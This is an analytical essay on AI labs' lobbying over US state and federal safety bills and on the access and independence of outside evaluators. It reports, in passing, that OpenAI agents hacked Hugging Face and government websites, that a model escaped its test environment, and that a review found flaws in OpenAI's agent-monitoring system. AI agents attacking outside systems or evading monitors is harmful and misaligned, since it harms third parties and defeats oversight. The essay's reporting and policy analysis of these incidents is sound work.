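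OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked legislators to limit the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had happened, and to drop a proposed new agency. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it that September.

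OpenAI had asked for licences but opposed a law that was milder than licensing. Anthropic got the text weakened and then gave it qualified support.

In 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53, which left out the earlier bill's liability clause. It required large developers to publish safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had a voluntary testing agreement with the US government, so this change could have let it use a voluntary commitment in place of the bill's legal requirements.

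The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. The version that became law late in the year was much closer to SB 53. Anthropic backed it, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

### Illinois adds an auditor

SB 53 and RAISE mostly require labs to publish and report information about themselves. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire third-party auditors and report each year on the results of independent testing. They must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent. The state can fine violators, but private citizens can't sue under the law, according to an article that SoylentNews reposted. The state senate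 passed the bill 52 to 5 in May 2026, and the house passed it within a week.

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said his company was pushing for similar laws in other states, apparently to avoid complying with many different ones. Cesar Fernandez, who handles relations with state governments for Anthropic, said the requirements matched what leading labs already did voluntarily. His remark makes the endorsement less impressive, since a company that supports a duty it already performs gives up little beyond the freedom to stop.

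Start-ups objected mainly to the expense. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reported that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. But a start-up with few lawyers is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue, so the law wouldn't require it to hire an auditor. Kudon's complaint would make sense if he expected legislators to lower the threshold later, or large customers to demand an audit from every supplier.

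Google's position is harder to establish. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, opposed SB 315. Its head, Adam Kovacevich, said the law would force companies to open sensitive systems to "untested auditors". The group has many members, so its opposition is only weak evidence of what Google wanted.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed again in July 2026, this time over a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic, which talks more about danger, backed a version that required independent testing every six months, while OpenAI backed a weaker version. The comparison is unusually clean because the two companies have similar products and were choosing between versions of the same bill in the same month.

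### Nineteen days offline

By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency laws were no longer enough. President Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a dangerous model. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft.

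On 12 June Anthropic had to cut off access to two of its models because the Commerce Department, citing national security risks, had restricted them under export control law. That law is designed to keep sensitive goods from foreign countries. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

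Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that the White House also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite two legal scholars who consider such presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reported that Representative Ted Lieu found it awkward that the department had needed an export law to stop models with dangerous hacking abilities. In the same month as the order, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the company wanted more government involvement in overseeing AI development so that it could slow down.

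Anthropic was not necessarily hypocritical in getting the order lifted. Amodei had asked for published tests by qualified outsiders, but the order came from officials using a law written for something else. The administration had also banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so the company had reason to wonder whether the next order would be about safety.

Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. At the annual rate of $65 billion it reached by the end of July, 19 days of revenue come to about $3.4 billion. The order covered only some of its models, so the real loss must have been smaller, but any company would want protection against a repeat. Fear of political abuse and fear of lost sales both lead to the same request, for a blocking power that officials can't easily use.

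### How to stop a model under Anthropic's bill

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. Anthropic confirmed it the same day. The draft required frontier developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Most of the argument since has been about how the government could stop a model, which would take several steps:

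1. An outside evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, examines the lab and its models. The lab may pay the evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, it tells the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
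4. The judge may do so only if the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk. The threatened damage must exceed $1 billion, or more than 50 people must be in danger of death or serious injury. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents the labs had recently disclosed caused damage or deaths on that scale.

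The test is based on risk rather than past damage, so a model could fail it before it had hurt anyone. But the requirement that the risk be "imminent" is strict. The damage in Amodei's September warning was far above $1 billion, but a judge might well decide that damage 6 to 12 months away is not imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, the government might have been unable to act on the danger Anthropic's chief executive was describing at the time.

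Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported that the draft would also have replaced state and local rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. Lawyers call this preemption. Supporters want companies to follow one set of rules instead of 50, and they argue that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. Opponents fear that Congress will pass a weak law and not update it as the technology changes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a House bill that would block state AI laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

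Anthropic's draft would have replaced much of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Anthropic had endorsed all three, the last only five months earlier.

### Mowshowitz's objections

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter TheZvi, called Anthropic's draft bill unacceptable in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that grew out of a compromise between Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. He thought Anthropic's draft had stronger transparency rules than the House bill but weaker enforcement and a broader override of state law. This suggested to him that Anthropic feared rules against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

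He also objected to the timing. The midterm elections were less than three weeks away, and he expected the next Congress to be more willing to regulate. An override passed before the new members arrived would have stopped the states from acting while giving little in return.

Mowshowitz had not read the whole bill when he wrote this, so the detailed criticism came from people he quoted. Nathan Calvin, the most specific of them, said that the Commerce Department would have to show why no alternative to suspension could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not defer to the department's opinion. The judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of not suspending the model. Calvin also believed that the override would stop state courts from suspending a model to protect people from an imminent catastrophe.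 He concluded that Americans would be less protected than under existing law.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, compared the draft with the framework that Anthropic published in June. In the framework, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Bores thought the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than state law, for example on how quickly labs must report incidents. If so, by Anthropic's own rule, the draft should have left state law alone. The framework itself gave labs 15 days to report a serious incident, while Illinois's SB 315 gives them three.

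Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more positive about the draft, calling it "pretty reasonable" and saying no other frontier lab had gone as far. He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information and liked that auditors would work for the lab continuously instead of visiting once. But the FRONTIER Act gave the government much more power to write detailed rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. The draft would also register auditors but not license them, so labs could shop for the cheapest and least demanding one.

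Licensing is not a complete answer, because it can give privileges to the companies that pass. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The state's AB 1405 was narrower, with a register and rules of conduct for AI auditors.

Bullock (2026) had set a stricter standard in July. In *Congress Should Do Something*, he called the first version of the Obernolte and Trahan proposal the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode state law so broadly. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's draft overrode more and enforced less, it's hard to see how it could meet that standard.

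Bullock defended the two weakest parts by arguing that broad rulemaking and an emergency shutdown are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he dislikes. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave a similar but less generous explanation, that Anthropic was terrified of giving the executive branch a flexible power to stop it. The June order makes both explanations plausible.

### Cimino's reply

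Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days, and TheZvi published the reply with objections. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices that had asked to see it. It left out some things Anthropic wanted, including Amodei's ideas on pace, which the company had not yet worked out how to write into law.

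Cimino said an override of state law should be narrow, "even scalpel-like". He pointed out that the draft still let states protect children and whistleblowers and let people sue under state common law. He promised to revise the text to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

He compared the procedure for blocking a model with the emergency powers that already exist for dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power, and said Anthropic also wanted to guard against abuse. Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even under workplace law, a judge can issue a temporary order before the company has had a chance to respond. He wanted the government to be able to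 block a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards.

Mowshowitz's proposal could help distinguish between Anthropic's possible motives. A quick hearing before an independent judge, even a few days after the order, should reassure the company if it mainly fears a vindictive president. If its main concern is losing a few days of sales, the hearing would have to come before the order.

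Cimino said the bill would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls, which is hard to reconcile with press reports that it barred every other agency from suspending a model. Both could be true if the text has an exception for those powers. If it doesn't, the bill would have outlawed something very similar to what the Commerce Department did in June.

Cimino defended the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds as copies of California's, though he was open to changing them. He also listed two additions Anthropic had made to the draft after the summer's incidents. One would let a judge halt a lab's internal use of a model as well as its release, and the other would require labs to report a model that broke out of its test environment and reached outside systems. Mowshowitz called the power over internal use a big improvement but complained that the attack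 on Hugging Face would have triggered nothing under the thresholds. That complaint is overstated if Cimino described the draft correctly, because OpenAI would have had to report the attack.

A week after the leak, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report from the political news outlet Punchbowl that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing their own bill on advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. The report doesn't specify whether Anthropic found the bill too strict, too weak or badly written, so it isn't proof that the company was obstructing regulation.

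### What Amodei asked for six weeks later

On 30 November, after the elections, Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called it "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" and organised it around five principles:

- Labs would assess a frontier model's risks before they started training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies, or third parties with a government licence, would test models and audit labs. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
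- Every frontier lab would accept embedded evaluators, much as banks accept supervisors.
- A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a set level of ability without matching improvements in safety.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei gave no values for those levels and would let an agency such as CAISI set them. He wanted the law to apply only to frontier companies.

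| Question | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| When can a model be stopped? | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Unacceptable risk, or ability that has outrun safety |
| Who decides? | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Regulators, through a defined process |
| Who checks the labs? | Registered evaluators | Government testers or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators |
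| What happens to state law? | The bill replaces state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States may go further in most areas |
| Is there a waiting period? | No | 60 to 90 days, or longer |
| Can people still sue? | Yes, under state common law | Yes, and obeying the new law is no defence |

The two documents differ most on the points that critics attacked in October. Amodei wrote that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on this and on lawsuits.

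Anthropic may have changed its mind because of the criticism. Or Amodei may always have wanted more than his lobbyists thought Congress would pass, or the company may offer strict rules to the public and milder ones to legislators. The next text that Cimino's team sends to Congress should show which explanation is right. If it still lets federal law override Illinois's audits, the essay was a poor guide to what Anthropic lobbies for.

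Mowshowitz worries that, under the first principle, a lab may give regulators one document and follow another. He points to Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its own use. Lawyers might advise this for innocent reasons, because a company can be fined for breaking a promise in the legal document and so will keep it short. But a law based on risk reports would then bind the labs only to the shorter version.

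Others criticised the essay from opposite sides. Representative Greg Casar said slowing down was not enough and promoted a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Hot Air argued that the testing would depend on organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. That worry is reasonable for the October draft, under which a lab could pay its own registered evaluator. It applies less to the essay, because government testers or a licensing agency could exclude anyone with such ties.

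Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, complained that rules for frontier labs alone let the established companies "close the club behind them", in the paraphrase of Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The waiting period would instead shrink the leading labs' advantage. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of a follower and has to wait 90 days before its best model can help build the next one. The follower can use that time to catch up, because its own models don't advance the frontier and so aren't subject to the wait. The leader would still make some progress using its staff and older models.

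A lab that had fallen behind might like such a rule for that reason. Freedom Bunker quotes a reader who noticed that Amodei wanted to stop recursive self-improvement just as Google seemed to be getting close to it. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed first place on a ranking of coding agents on 18 November. But Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, before any of those releases.

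### Money for elections

Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its first backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. Lonsdale has complained about outside groups that campaign for stricter rules, though Leading the Future is an outside group too. The fund chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress.

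Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of July. Anthropic could easily afford the gift whether it acted from sincere concern or commercial strategy, so the gift shows which laws it wants but doesn't reveal its motive.

Meta gave $65 million to political groups for the midterms and then took back $25 million, according to a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer, quoted by TheZvi. The remaining $40 million was still twice what Anthropic gave. The safety campaigners took the refund as a sign that the politics had turned in their favour.

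Brockman's donations are the most awkward for OpenAI. They came from him, not the company, and a person can oppose state laws while wanting a federal one. But when he and Altman asked for limits on how far AI may surpass people in November 2026, he had spent the previous year paying for a campaign against one of the few legislators to pass a frontier safety law. Donors who change their minds can sometimes get their money back, as Meta's refund shows.

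### The record by lab

| Lab | What it has asked for in public | What it has done about actual rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory tests, a power to block models, a slower pace | Softened SB 1047, then gave it qualified support. Backed SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and the stricter Massachusetts text. Drafted a federal bill that would override much of the state law it had backed |
| OpenAI | Licences in 2023, limits on superhuman AI in 2026 | Resisted the EU's high-risk label for general-purpose models. Opposed SB 1047 and asked for another way to comply with SB 53. Backed SB 315 and the weaker Massachusetts text |
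| Google | Demis Hassabis wants an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers | Opposed SB 1047. Belongs to a trade group that opposed SB 315 |
| Meta | Signed the voluntary White House accord | Opposed SB 1047. Spent heavily on the 2026 elections |
| xAI | Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace | Musk supported SB 1047 |

Anthropic's public and private positions matched on transparency, outside evaluation and exemptions for small companies. They differed on who could stop Anthropic and how easily. A company whose concern is sincere but also shaped by its interests would be expected to soften its draft on that point. OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction, from resisting binding rules in 2022 and 2024 to supporting audits in Illinois, though it still preferred the milder text in Massachusetts.

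### What the exemptions rule out

Every bill that Anthropic supported exempted small developers. SB 1047 based the exemption on training cost, while SB 53 and SB 315 base it on revenue. The June framework would cover only developers that train very large models (more than 10^25 calculations) and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Smaller developers would avoid the compliance costs that make strict rules profitable for large companies.

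The spending condition makes a difference for rich newcomers, but not for typical start-ups, which are exempt either way. A lab that spent $1.2 billion a year on research but had sold almost nothing would be exempt under SB 315's revenue test and covered under Anthropic's framework. Someone worried about dangerous models would want to close this gap because a model's danger doesn't depend on sales, but so would someone worried about competitors, because a lab with that much money is the kind of newcomer that threatens Anthropic.

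The exemptions therefore make it very unlikely that Anthropic wrote these rules to drive out small companies. But they don't protect large developers of open-weight models, and they might not cover a successful Chinese open-weight developer.

The blocking clause in the October draft is better evidence on that question. Anthropic proposed a blocking power so hard to use that critics thought it would protect every developer, including Anthropic's rivals. A lab that wanted to get rid of open models would have asked for a power that officials could use quickly and on slight evidence. The draft looks like an attempt by Anthropic to protect itself from the government, and it would have been of little use against other developers.

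Cimino's promised revision could be harder on open models. He said Anthropic would clarify that states can regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. A state that required this ability of open-weight developers, who can't shut down published copies, would in effect forbid open release by any developer above the revenue threshold. Anthropic offered the change in response to critics who wanted stronger safety rules, so it is probably not a ploy against open models. Legislators could avoid the problem as California did in 2024, by limiting the requirement to copies that the developer still controls.

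## Do the labs accept costs and findings they do not control?

A lab risks little by endorsing a strict bill that legislators are still debating. It takes a more immediate risk when it lets outsiders publish what they find in its offices, or when it stops training a model that competitors are trying to match. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders in, and both paused some of their training during the year.

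### What makes an evaluator independent

In the early 2000s the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client, and AI evaluators face similar temptations. An evaluator may depend on one lab for most of its work. Its staff may still own shares in a lab where they used to work, or hope for a job at one later.

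Payment is only one of the things a reader would want to know about an evaluator:

- who chose it
- who pays it
- what it may see, and for how long
- who may edit or block its report
- whom it may tell if it finds something dangerous

Even an evaluator with ample money of its own learns little if the lab gives it too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. NPR reported that several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

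Financial auditors also have legal backing that most AI evaluators lack. Publicly traded American companies must publish audited accounts and tell investors if they dismiss their auditor. A lab that dislikes a voluntary evaluator can choose not to invite it back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the AI companies "have all the bargaining power".

### A promise of editorial independence

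Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported that both companies had privately been asking for a good deal of control. Two people familiar with the talks said the labs wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

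Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

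Neither company flatly denied the story, and Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports. The claim about strict control comes from anonymous people who may have wanted to pressure the labs during a negotiation. But Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Technology companies commonly use such clauses, but this one could cover a great deal because nearly everything about an unreleased model is confidential.

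The shift came before Reuters published its article, so the article didn't cause it, although the companies may have known that reporters were asking questions. The evaluators had also made public demands. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the letter on minimum conditions, which asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Alternatively, the labs' lawyers may have started by asking for more than they expected to get. The terms the labs finally signed are better evidence than their opening position.

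### Six people inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR had company hardware, office space and access to its systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them in public without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on risk.

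These terms are close to what Amodei promised, but so far they apply only to METR. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

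SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy Anthropic while writing the review.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, is in a weaker position than METR. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, and in October the two had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. As a new firm, Faculty presumably needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". By that standard, Faculty's reports will be harder to use than METR's.

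Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people reading a frontier lab's internal documents would spend most of their time keeping up. A small team can still discourage carelessness if employees can't predict which files it will open, but it can't assure the public that nothing has gone wrong in the files it didn't read.

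A second difference from banking is enforcement power. Bank examiners usually keep their findings confidential, but they work for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so publishing is almost its only power. A redaction therefore weakens METR more than it would a bank examiner.

### What OpenAI signed in November

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI promised "deep access" to internal models and systems. California had sued OpenAI that week, citing about 80 incidents as evidence that the company had lost control of its models. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord.

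The agreements give much less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI into the conversation before discussing anything substantial.

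Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI's monitoring would detect a model that tried. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out these terms and concludes that none of the four assessments covers the main job of an embedded evaluator, which is to check whether the lab follows its own safety rules.

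| Evaluator and lab | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems | No veto. Narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff for four months | Two reports, after any redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run at first | Findings published after redactions |
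| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests for six weeks | Nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR is in the table twice, which makes it useful for comparing the labs. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI had already asked METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, so distrust of METR's competence can't easily explain the narrower terms. But OpenAI may worry more about secrets, because METR also has staff inside OpenAI's main competitor.

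OpenAI told the public radio reporters that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It has planned a second, broader assessment with Transluce for early 2027. If evaluators don't get wider access in that assessment or later ones, critics will be right that Altman has abandoned his promise rather than just been late in keeping it.

### Three dismissals

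In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed that this was the reason for the dismissals and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

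Both accounts could be accurate, because an employee who tells an evaluator more than a policy allows breaks the policy and also helps the evaluator. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what information the employees shared, whether the evaluators were entitled to it and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. Both OpenAI and the people it dismissed would have to reveal confidential material to prove their cases.

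Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. He is not neutral, but whoever is right in the dispute, an employee who had just seen three colleagues dismissed would have an obvious reason to be careful with METR. The approved list in Apollo's agreement gives employees another reason to stay silent. Anthropic's instruction to staff to share information with METR should encourage them to speak, if they believe it.

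Balesni also said that in the week he left, evaluators were still bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations, given Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

### What happened to unwelcome findings

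OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. METR took no payment. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps.

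OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the analysis. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. Redwood Research adds that the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

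A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could have withdrawn access or refused to invite the investigators again. The investigators partly agreed. They told Reuters that they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of discouraging labs from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

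The terms were stricter in another review at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they had done so in some earlier evaluations. Withholding some details is reasonable because an attacker could use an unrepaired flaw. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the repairs.

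A more embarrassing result for Anthropic came in November, when METR found that the company's development had roughly doubled in speed. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times the speed of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had supplied the data and let METR publish the conclusion. A company that wanted evaluators only for advertising would have had a strong reason to prevent publication.

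But METR also said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including its analysis of what might slow development down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This investigation began before the embedded evaluators arrived, so the narrower redactions that Anthropic promised in October may not have applied to it.

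### Secrets that are also evidence

The labs have a reasonable case for some secrecy. An evaluator who learns how one lab trains its models could take the method to another, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The labs have discussed barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets with little harm to the evaluation. They have also discussed having employees watch evaluators work, which would make it harder for a worried employee to speak freely.

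McCandlish's two reasons for the redactions are hard to separate, because the same facts would help a competitor and show how dangerous the acceleration is. A sincere lab and a purely commercial one would both want to hide them. Someone with no commercial interest could read the unredacted version and tell the public whether METR's conclusions follow from it. CAISI could do this, since American labs already give it unreleased models to test. The lab would keep its secrets from competitors but lose control over who judged the evidence.

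### Who pays METR?

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR also tells prospective donors that it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It has acknowledged that its access to the models still gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

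METR's income is growing fast, so it can now refuse a lab's terms more easily than it could in 2024. It received $13.6 million in contributions that year, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and Anthropic, at the revenue it had reached by July, takes in $71 million in less than ten hours.

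Some critics say that money from outside the labs isn't enough to make evaluators independent, because they share funders, friends and former colleagues with the labs. METR's founder used to work at OpenAI. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in its early years and later funded Apollo. According to a report that TheZvi cites, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. That price makes Goodfire an unusual outside inspector, even if its refusal shows that it values its independence.

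Personal ties could make evaluators lenient in ways they don't notice. People who trained at the same labs may look for the same problems, miss the same ones, and share the belief that a careful lab should keep building. But few people without experience at a lab know enough to do the work, and those who fear AI may be harsher judges than an accounting firm with no opinion about it. The published record doesn't suggest that evaluators avoid criticism. METR reported Anthropic's acceleration, and Transluce, which tests models for OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked government websites. But the public can't see the criticisms that evaluators left out, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that such worries had influenced them.

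Koivula and Tlaie propose that the labs pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They estimate that if each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would pay between $10 million and $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would switch to evaluating a different company after a set period. The labs could still threaten to stop paying all the evaluators, but no lab could punish one evaluator by taking away its contract. Anthropic could act on its stated preference for pooled funding by paying into such a fund before a law requires it.

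### Does evaluation put the burden on the wrong side?

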